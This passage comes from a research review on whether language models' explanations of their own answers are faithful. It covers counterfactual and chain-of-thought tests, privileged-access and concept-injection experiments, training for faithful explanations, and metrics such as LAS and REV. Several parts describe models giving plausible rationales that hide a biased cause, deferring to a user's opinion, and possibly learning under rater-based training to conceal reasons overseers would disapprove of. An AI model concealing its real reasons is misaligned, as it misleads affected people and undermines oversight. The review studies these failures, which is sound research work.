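The test may also require little self-knowledge. In an example from the study, the model turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any competent classifier would call the new version positive. The simplest prompt doesn't tell the model that it is also the classifier. Larger models may succeed because they are better at writing clearly positive reviews and at classifying them. The study didn't compare each model's edits with edits written by another model, which would help to separate these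 abilities.

A successful edit also doesn't show that every change in it was necessary. The bank's model could produce a successful edit that moves the applicant out of Elmfield and removes her missed payments, even though the move alone would have gotten the loan approved. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit preserved and found that most edits stayed close to it, but they don't claim that these were the smallest edits that would have worked.

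The prompts also affected the results, and an explanation can look more human while describing the model less well. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its label and then changed only those. Its edits usually matched the human evidence better, but for Qwen 72B on film reviews the success rate fell from 94.0% to 82.9%.

Dhaini and colleagues adapted the test by editing the explanation instead of the input. A model answers the question from the explanation alone, edits the explanation to support a different answer, and answers again. This checks whether the explanation's content determines the answer a reader would draw from it, but reveals less about what produced the original answer.

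### Chance, wording, stored knowledge and strange text

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One reason is that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on part of their data and found large variation in all the older tests but very little in CC-SHAP. Researchers can limit this variation by always taking the most likely output, as Kalyvas and colleagues did, or by averaging many runs, as in the nursing example. Taking the most likely output makes a study repeatable, but its results may not apply if customers get randomly sampled answers.

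Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, which in a sense makes the comma a real cause and any explanation that omits it incomplete. But if an extra space would have changed the answer about the old man as easily as "greyish" did, the example is better evidence that the model is unstable than that it had a hidden reason. For a fair test, researchers should also report how often meaningless edits change the answer, so that readers can compare that rate with the test's result.

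Models can also answer from stored knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite cases where a model still predicted a review's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it. They accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that credits those words. It isn't conclusive, though, because an answer can have more than one sufficient reason. If an applicant has no income and a forged passport, either fact is a good enough reason to refuse the application, so deleting one doesn't change the decision.

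Finally, edited text may be unlike what the model normally reads or writes. It can provoke a refusal, and text the model wrote may contain patterns that it recognises and favours. Siegel and colleagues had a model rate how natural their insertions sounded. Many sentences in the top 20% were still odd, so they kept only the top 5%. One of those describes a teacher trying to have her class "exultantly enjoy a field trip". Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of their planted mistakes plausible, so a model might reasonably ignore up to a fifth of them.

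The tests are still of some use despite these objections. Repeated runs and neutral edits can deal with much of the first two problems. Stored knowledge and unnatural text are more serious, because they make it unclear what an unchanged answer means.

### Testing the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the older tests on the same models and questions. The table gives the percentage of 100 e-SNLI items that each test counted as faithful.

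| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, assistant version | Falcon 40B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 23 | 58 |
| Biased prompt | 1 | 38 | 6 | 100 |
| Chain cut short | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistake added | 58 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Chain reworded | 47 | 71 | 88 | 100 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, is the clearest example of scores that don't reflect the quality of a model's explanations. The edits don't affect its answers, so on every test except the first it scores 100 if the test counts an unchanged answer as faithful and 0 if the test requires a change.

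Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. They are right that an unfaithful explanation can pass, since a model could produce answers and explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. But their conclusion understates what failures show. When swapping the applicants' sexes changes a model's choice, gender affected the computation, and researchers can establish that without examining the model's internals.

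When tests disagree, researchers can't tell which is wrong unless they have explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Repeating the whole input is a known bad explanation, yet the original counterfactual test gives it a perfect score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) creates other bad explanations by giving the explanation generator only the label, only the premise or only the hypothesis. A generator given only the hypothesis can't explain how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a good test should score its explanations lower. This method can expose a test that misses gross failures, but it can't confirm that a test recognises a faithful explanation, because a generator given all three inputs may still be unfaithful.

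Hint experiments supply one known cause of a model's answer, but many other causes remain unknown. Work on checking the tests is at an early stage. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, proposes a framework for examining how reliable existing tests of chains of thought are. For a stricter check, researchers could train a model to follow a rule they chose, such as refusing everyone from Elmfield, and then see which tests give "because you live in Elmfield" a higher faithfulness score than a paragraph about rent.

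### Are larger models more faithful?

Published results on model size seem to contradict each other, largely because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What earns a high score | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | The answer changes when someone cuts or corrupts the chain | Lower on most tasks |
| Siegel and colleagues | The explanation mentions influential insertions more often than others | Higher |
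| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit changes its label | Higher |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Several tests, including CC-SHAP | No clear trend |

Lanham and colleagues measured whether the answer depends on the written steps. A larger model can do more without writing anything down, so cutting its reasoning short affects the answer less. They also found less faithful reasoning on easier versions of addition problems, which fits this interpretation. Siegel and colleagues measured whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. Across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models within each family did better on this measure, as did models that were more accurate on the task.

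One pair of models could produce both results. Suppose a large model refuses the applicant because of her district, would do so without a chain of thought, and gives "she lives in Elmfield" as its reason. Cutting the chain changes nothing, so the model does badly on Lanham and colleagues' test, but the reason it gives is correct. Suppose a small model reads "Elmfield", writes a paragraph about rent, and bases its refusal on that paragraph. Its answer depends on the chain, but the chain doesn't show that the decision came from her district.

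Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size, which is weak evidence either way. They compared models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 100 items per task, and say they could neither detect nor exclude an effect of size.

Larger models probably mention the influences on their answers more reliably, at least on the everyday tasks Siegel and colleagues used. On those tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones people would accept. Siegel and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a model has reason to conceal what influenced its answer. If developers trained models both to do well on these tests and to please human raters, the models might learn to explain themselves faithfully except where the raters would disapprove. They might then omit a preference for applicants from richer districts, for example.

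### What each result lets a developer claim

If the bank ran all these tests on its loan model, each would support a different statement.

| Test | What the bank could claim | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a word or concept | "Our explanations mention this share of the tested changes that altered a decision" | Causes that nobody tested, and whether the stated reasons are true |
| Edit the chain of thought | "The decision depends on the written reasoning" | Why the model wrote that reasoning |
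| Unlearn a step | "The decision relies on this piece of information" | Whether unlearning also damaged something else |
| Compare influences with CC-SHAP | "The decision and the explanation draw on the same parts of the application" | Whether the explanation describes those parts honestly |
| Try the model's own edit | "This change reverses this decision" | Whether a smaller or different change would too |

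A chain of thought that fails a faithfulness test isn't always worthless. Barez and colleagues distinguish three cases. A chain that rationalises an answer caused by a biased prompt is actively misleading. If the model silently corrects an error, its answer may still be right, but nobody should rely on the written reasoning. If the model uses a shortcut without mentioning it, they consider the chain incomplete but not false, and useful after validation. An unmentioned shortcut can be invisible in the text, so finding it may require access to the model's internals.

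Most of these claims are about averages, so an applicant can't use them to judge whether her own explanation is sound. The bank can check the model's own edit, though, by trying it on her application before showing it to her. If the model proposes clearing her missed payments, it will refuse the edited application too, and the bank will know not to give her that advice.

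## Can models know and report their own reasons?

Running the application again can show that the model's advice is wrong, but not whether the model could have given better advice. If the network had no usable information about Elmfield's effect when it wrote the text, there is little point in asking it for reasons. If it had that information but didn't use it, training might help.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

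Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, takes the first view. When the clerk asks why the model refused the loan, the model produces a second text the same way it produced the first, one token at a time, without looking up how the refusal came about. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, weights or activations behind the refusal. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to that information while it writes, the text cannot reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations* because they stand outside the output they are about.

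This description of text generation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the conditional premise. The studies Sarkar cites, in which models misreported their reasons, show that models often lack the information or fail to use it, but not that they can never have it.

There is also reason to think that some of this information is available. When a transformer writes its reply to the clerk, each new token can draw on activations from earlier tokens, including those at the point where the model produced "refuse". If units in the middle layers responded to "Elmfield", later layers can still use their activity. So the information needed for an accurate report exists, at least while the application is in the conversation and the same model is answering. But the network may not use it, and in the "36 + 59" case it apparently didn't.

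An explanation of a model's output can also be accurate without access to the model's internal workings. A clerk who has seen the model refuse forty applicants from Elmfield can correctly explain the next refusal. Sarkar's examples of real explanations include LIME, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A model might also guess its reasons correctly from general knowledge, so an accurate self-explanation does not show that it has information about itself that others lack.

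Sarkar advises that when a user asks for an explanation, the system should say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. This advice doesn't depend on the theory. Offering these arguments is close to what Herrewijnen and colleagues propose. The disclaimer is too strong if models can sometimes report their reasons, which is a question for experiments.

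### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

*Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked for it by asking models about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the continuation it would write for the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount". The model had to answer without writing any reasoning first. To check the answer, they gave the model the same text to continue in a separate conversation. If it continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u".

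Models predicted their own behaviour poorly until Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of it. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets then rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. This rise alone is little evidence of self-knowledge, because another model could also learn about GPT-4o from 30,000 examples. The researchers therefore trained other models on the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o itself, and training on more examples did not close the gap.

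In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. They did not train it further on questions about its hypothetical behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

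Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally producing "Fuji" and then picking out the second letter. If so, it has access to its answer but not necessarily to the reasons for it. The bank's model could predict that it would refuse an application without identifying Elmfield as the cause.

In the test closest to explanation, models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. Another model could therefore learn when Llama would change its answer just as well as Llama could. On longer outputs, the models could not beat a simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's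 main character.

The gap of almost 17 points between the two models is also hard to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which reports a negative result, points out that models differ in their training data and in how they tend to generalise. Because of these differences, a model may predict itself better than another model does, without any introspection. For example, GPT-4o might have a strong tendency to continue "Mount" with "Everest", which would make it hard to train to predict Llama's preference for "Fuji". A near-copy of Llama would share that preference and might predict Llama as well as Llama does. These differences are less of a problem in the second experiment, which compares a model with its own earlier version.

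*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports more positive results. It introduces a benchmark, Introspect-Bench, and finds that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without specific training for it, although their performance did not readily transfer across models or tasks. Models may have access to some facts about themselves and not others, which would explain the conflicting results and fit the failures Binder and colleagues found.

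### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Mayne and colleagues looked for privileged access in explanations. Explanations had helped their predictors, but perhaps any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped as much. They therefore replaced each explanation with one that another model had written for the same question, and compared the scores on their measure, NSG. They used several controls:

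- The other model had to have given the same answer, since otherwise its explanation would argue for the wrong conclusion.
- It had to come from a different family, because related models may have similar habits.
- The predictors came from outside both families, in case models favour text that resembles their own.
- Only the three best models in each family took part, so that no explanation lost merely because a weak model had written it.

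| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanations (%) | NSG with another model's (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The difference is probably real, but it is small. It is positive in all five families, and even for Gemma 3 the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.6 points. However, another model's explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong on somewhat under 30% of the pairs, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction per hundred.

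One case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of factors, including low pay and an entry-level job. For a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors guessed the model's answer correctly after reading its own explanation and incorrectly after reading the other model's.

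Reasoning models may have another advantage, because they can draw on their own chain of thought when they write the explanation. This can't fully explain the results, since the Gemma models don't produce one. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also each kept an advantage for their own explanations over the other's (3.4 and 8.9 points, respectively).

Mayne and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model or its relatives, which is evidence against the view that they are only general knowledge about the subject. It doesn't establish the stronger conclusion Mayne and colleagues draw, that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The other models were explaining their own answers, and had no information about the model they stood in for except that it had given the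 same answer. The outside models in Binder and colleagues' study had thousands of examples. Someone who had studied a thousand of GPT-5.2's decisions might explain the next one better than GPT-5.2 does. And because Mayne and colleagues excluded related models, the advantage may belong to the model family rather than the individual model.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model's text can contain information about its internal state. In the method, *concept injection*, the researcher plants a known state in the model and checks whether the model reports it. To get a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during a conversation and asked whether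 it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. Finally, the report must rest on an internal representation of the state. A pattern for "love" might fail this last condition by simply making the word "love" more likely, so that the model writes "I am thinking about love" without representing that state internally. Lindsey therefore asked whether there was an injected thought, because making words about love more likely would not by itself make the model answer "yes". Lindsey treats such an answer as indirect evidence for the last condition,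 not proof.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when the pattern was at the right layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that they had almost no false alarms, so the successes were not lucky guesses. It also describes work by Rivera and Africa, who raised detection to as much as 95.5% with light fine-tuning. Their models named 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training. The low rate in ordinary models may therefore be partly due to how developers trained them.

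Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the clerk's question because it concerns why the model produced an earlier output. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a "bread" pattern to the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account must have depended on its earlier activations, which Sarkar's argument would rule out. Lindsey had planted both the word and the apparent intention, so the account was false and could mislead a reader even though it drew on the model's internal state.

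Lindsey warns that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that concept injection is unlike anything that happens in normal use. Even in the successful trials, researchers could check only the detection and the name of the concept. When Claude described the injected thought as overly intense, it may have made that up. Noticing an injected concept is also easier than working out which of twenty facts in a loan application led to a refusal.

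### Training on measured influence

If models have some information about themselves but rarely use it, training might teach them to. The difficulty is finding correct explanations to train on. Human explanations won't do, because people don't know the model's reasons either. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used feature attribution instead. They hid each word of an input in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

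influence of a word = *p*(answer | full input) − *p*(answer | input with the word hidden)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.4 when "hate" is hidden. The influence of "hate" is then 0.5. The researchers took the most influential word in each input and turned it into explanations of three styles:

- *attribution*, which names the word: "hate"
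- *redaction*, which repeats the sentence with "hate" blacked out
- *counterfactual*, which replaces the word to change the answer: "I love waking up early"

They trained two older open models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on 50,000 such explanations at a time, mixed with ordinary instructions so that the models wouldn't lose their other abilities. The tasks were labelling the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and sorting news by topic. To score an explanation, they edited the input according to it and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training.

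| Model and style | Tweets | SNLI | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| 7B, redaction | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, attribution | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

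Fifteen of the eighteen scores rose. Training on the tasks' correct labels without explanations mostly had little effect or lowered the scores, so the explanations caused the improvement. The final scores look low because hiding one word is often not enough to change an answer. On tweets, hiding the word with the greatest measured influence changed the 7B model's answer in only 34.2% of a sample of training cases. Hiding the word the model itself chose had nearly as much effect, at 30.0%.

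Some of the improvement carried over to explanations of a different form. After training on single-word explanations, the 13B model also improved from 23.4% to 43.5% on tweets when it could list any number of words. For one style, the benefit extended to tasks not used in training. Doi and colleagues also report consistent transfer between styles. For example, a model trained only to name the important word became better at editing a sentence to reverse its own answer.

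Transfer between styles suggests that the models learned more than a format. But they may have learned only which words usually determine a tweet's sentiment, and "hate" would be a good guess for almost any model. Researchers could test this with the comparison Binder and colleagues used, by training a second model on the first model's explanations and checking whether it identifies the first model's important words equally well. The training also doesn't show whether models can accurately report their reasons in full sentences, which is what the loan applicant receives.

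### Rewarding reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on full chains of thought. One of their cases is a story in which a woman eats a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning. The question is whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. With that remark in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b answered "no". Without it, the answer was "yes". The training works like this:

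1. The researchers prepare two versions of the question, one with the user's opinion and one without.
2. The model answers both, and they save its reasoning and answers.
3. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the version with the opinion, together with the model's reasoning and answer. It predicts what the model answered without the opinion. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
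4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence explicitly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The researchers then repeat the process, for up to six rounds.

After training, the model reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, said that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered "no". It still deferred to the user. The training rewards it for disclosing the user's influence, not for resisting it.

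On SNLI, the simulator had detected 12% of the cases where such a cue changed the answer. After training it detected 87%, while wrongly reporting an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Since a model could reach 100% detection by blaming the user every time, Hase and Potts combine the two figures in a score called *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly left alone)

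If the false-alarm rate were 3%, G-mean on SNLI would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97), or 0.34, to √(0.87 × 0.97), or 0.92. A model that always reported an influence would score 0. Across four datasets, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. Asking for faithful reasoning worked less well than training. For Qwen3-235B, even the best prompt, which described the test itself, scored 25 points lower.

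The method did much less for ordinary questions. Hase and Potts also trained models with follow-ups that changed the subject of a question or replaced "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets even that gain came from the models' answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning text. Accuracy didn't improve on MMLU. Training with cues didn't help with these follow-ups, nor did training with these follow-ups help with cues.

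Training on MMLU taught Qwen3-235B to disclose cues that led it to choose an option, but hardly ever cues that led it to reject one, such as a fake comment in the prompt marking the option as incorrect. Its G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. If the model had learned to report its reasons in general, the difference between these gains should have been smaller. A bank that trained its model to disclose the effect of customers' opinions could not assume that the model would also disclose the effect of their addresses.

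### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models reasons that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is buying a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. A negative weight on ceiling height, for example, means that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. They scored each option by multiplying every attribute's value by its weight and adding up the results. Each decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score.

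The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They calculated the weights the models were using from the models' later choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

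Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This is good evidence that training can improve reports, because the weights for the second half were also random, and the models had seen them only in the form of choices.

The training also helped with preferences the models already had. For new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This test is closer to real use but gives weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's existing idea of what Valjean would like is probably conventional, and an outsider could guess it. The training may have taught the models to express such guesses as well-scaled numbers.

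Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences, without any process that inspects how they choose. Whether the models introspect hardly matters to the bank as long as the reports are accurate, but it does matter when the model changes, because a learned description could then be out of date.

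### What a training result has to show

The main danger is rewarding how an explanation looks. If the bank's loan officers rate the model's explanations and the bank trains it on the ones they prefer, the paragraphs about rent and missed payments will become clearer and more sympathetic, and complaints may fall, but the outcome will still depend on Elmfield. Higher ratings would not indicate progress, since Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that plausibility was almost unrelated to predictive value. Plunkett and colleagues add that rewarding a model's reasoning text directly could teach it to hide its reasons.

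Scoring explanations against the model's behaviour, as all three training studies did, avoids the crudest form of this problem. It doesn't remove it entirely, because a model can learn to write whatever sentence satisfies the test. To show that explanations have become truer, a result should meet several further conditions:

- The explanations name an influence when it is present and leave it out when it is absent. Hase and Potts' results on cues do this well.
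- The improvement comes from the text, and not from a model whose answers have become easier to predict.
- It extends to kinds of influence that the training did not cover. Here the cues against an option are a warning.
- When the model's behaviour changes, its explanations change too, without new training on explanations.

Anyone who claims that a model has privileged access to its own reasons also needs to compare the model's explanations with those of another model trained on the same material. This comparison is unnecessary for a bank that only wants accurate explanations.

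The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet by learning a stock phrase. Binder and colleagues tested something like it for a model's predictions of its output, and the bank could do the same for reasons. It could train the model to disclose the effect of the applicant's district, then retrain only its decisions so that living in Elmfield no longer affects them but driving a delivery van does. If the explanations begin to cite her job, they are following the decisions, but if they still cite Elmfield, the first round of training only taught the model to mention the district.

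## Can the quality of a free-text explanation be scored?

A model can name the true cause of its answer and still explain it badly. "Refused: Elmfield" is accurate but would leave many of the applicant's questions unanswered. The bank's paragraph about missed payments and rent reads well but leaves out the real cause.

Researchers who score the *quality* of an explanation assess whether it makes a good case for its answer. The bank's paragraph would score well on most of their measures. This is a problem only if someone mistakes a high score for evidence of faithfulness.

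### Comparing an explanation with a human one

The oldest automatic method compares a generated explanation with a human-written one for the same item. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that two texts share. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that nearly all the earlier systems they reviewed had been evaluated by similarity to human explanations, usually with BLEU.

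*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) includes an e-SNLI item that shows the weakness of scoring an explanation by its word overlap with a human-written one. The premise is that a man in an oven mitt is about to cook some meat, and the hypothesis is that a man is cooking something to eat. The crowdworker wrote "Meat is cooked in a kitchen, and is a food that you eat", and added that an oven mitt implies hot utensils. GPT-3 wrote "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of three raters preferred GPT-3's explanation, but BLEU would score it close to zero because it shares only the words "is", "to", "food" and "eat" with the crowdworker's, and no two-word sequence. The absurd sentence "Meat is cooked in a kitchen, and is a food that you never eat" would score far better, because 13 of its 14 words match.

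BLEU also misranks explanations when the model's prediction is wrong. If the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation supporting A will look more like the human reference than one supporting B.

The comparison is fairer for extractive rationales, because the person and the model mark words in the same text. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had four open models classify texts and mark the words that supported each classification. They measured the match with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

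kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each mark 4 words of a 20-word film review, with 2 words in common. They agree on 16 of the 20 words (2 marked and 14 unmarked), or 80%. Two annotators who each marked a fifth of the words at random would agree on 68%, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

| Text | Kappa between models and people |
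|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles, excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News articles, abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Evidence about climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement on Danish and Italian translations of the reviews was also mostly moderate, but Mistral's fell to 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian. It still classified the reviews almost perfectly in both languages. Film reviews and reports of overtime contain obvious words to mark ("hours" and "day" for overtime), while abuse of vulnerability is often only implied.

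The climate scores are low partly because the task is hard for people. The three human annotators had an average agreement of only 0.36 (kappa) with each other. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, but it didn't specify a place or period, so it was unclear which evidence was relevant.

Brandl and Eberle also masked the marked words in the film reviews and some of the news articles. Masking the words the models chose lowered the probability of the correct answer at least as much as masking the words humans chose. A poor match with human rationales therefore doesn't mean a model marked the wrong words.

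### What crowdworkers preferred in 2021

Human raters can recognise a good explanation that shares no wording with the reference. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed crowdworkers a question, its correct answer and two explanations, one from GPT-3 and one human-written from an existing dataset, and asked which they preferred. Three raters judged each of 250 items per dataset. The table shows the percentage of votes for the GPT-3 explanation first and the human one second. The rest were ties.

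| Dataset | GPT-3 imitates the dataset's explanations | GPT-3 imitates the researchers' explanations | Same, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

Better examples in the prompt helped on all three datasets. The victory on CoS-E means little, given how poor that dataset's explanations are.

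The filter in the last column is a model smaller than GPT-3 that predicts whether crowdworkers would find an explanation acceptable. It is trained on their judgments of a sample of GPT-3's explanations. For each new item, GPT-3 writes five explanations and the filter picks one. On CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted the filter's choice 59.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a random choice. The highest possible score was 82.0%, because for the other items none of the five explanations was acceptable to all three raters.

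The ratings depend on style more than is ideal. A version of the filter without access to the question still succeeded 47.3% of the time. Acceptability also correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with factual accuracy (0.17), and hardly at all with whether the explanation contained new information (0.05).

The raters also often disagreed. For the filtered ECQA explanations, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.05. Alpha tends to be low when most votes go the same way, but a 70% majority is not lopsided enough to easily explain a value this low.

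These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The model was an early version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning. It also received the correct answer with each question, so it may often have been explaining an answer it would not have given. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it could explain answers it had not predicted just as well as its own, and advised against using its explanations in real applications.

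### When the explanation gives away the answer

If human ratings are slow and partly a matter of style, researchers could instead measure how much an explanation helps a second model reach the answer. The obstacle is label leakage. Take the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, which Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, use to compare four explanations:

- *facts*: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses
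- *facts with leak*: the same facts, followed by "The answer is True"
- *restatement*: Chuck Norris could ride a horse
- *bare leak*: "The answer is True"

The explanation that only reveals the answer lets a reader answer correctly every time but teaches nothing about horses. A good score should rank the first two explanations about equally, and well above the other two.

Simply penalising leakage would not work, because good explanations usually make the answer guessable. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. Their measure, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), therefore controls for leakage. A simulator model tries to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy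 over the input alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 100%. The other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 17 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 10) / 2, or 5 points.

Two versions of a T5 system tested on e-SNLI had nearly the same BLEU score (19.5 and 19.4) but very different scores for leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The first generated its explanations without its own answer as input and had a LAS of −15.8, while the second was given its answer and scored 4.3. Crowdworkers' ratings did not track LAS either. The strongest predictor of these ratings was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone, so the raters may have been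 favoring explanations that leaked the answer.

The worked example shows the weakness of LAS, because 10 explanations determine half the score. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and LAS is undefined. The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took its place on 600 items, their item-level scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the simulator's.

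Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV measures how much the real explanation adds to it:

REV = log *p*(answer | restatement and explanation) − log *p*(answer | restatement)

Suppose an evaluator model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 after reading the restatement, and 0.9 after also reading that cold slows decay. REV is then log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the restatement should score about 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. In tests on ECQA, REV gave restatements low scores while LAS gave them quite high ones, but REV is designed to score restatements low.

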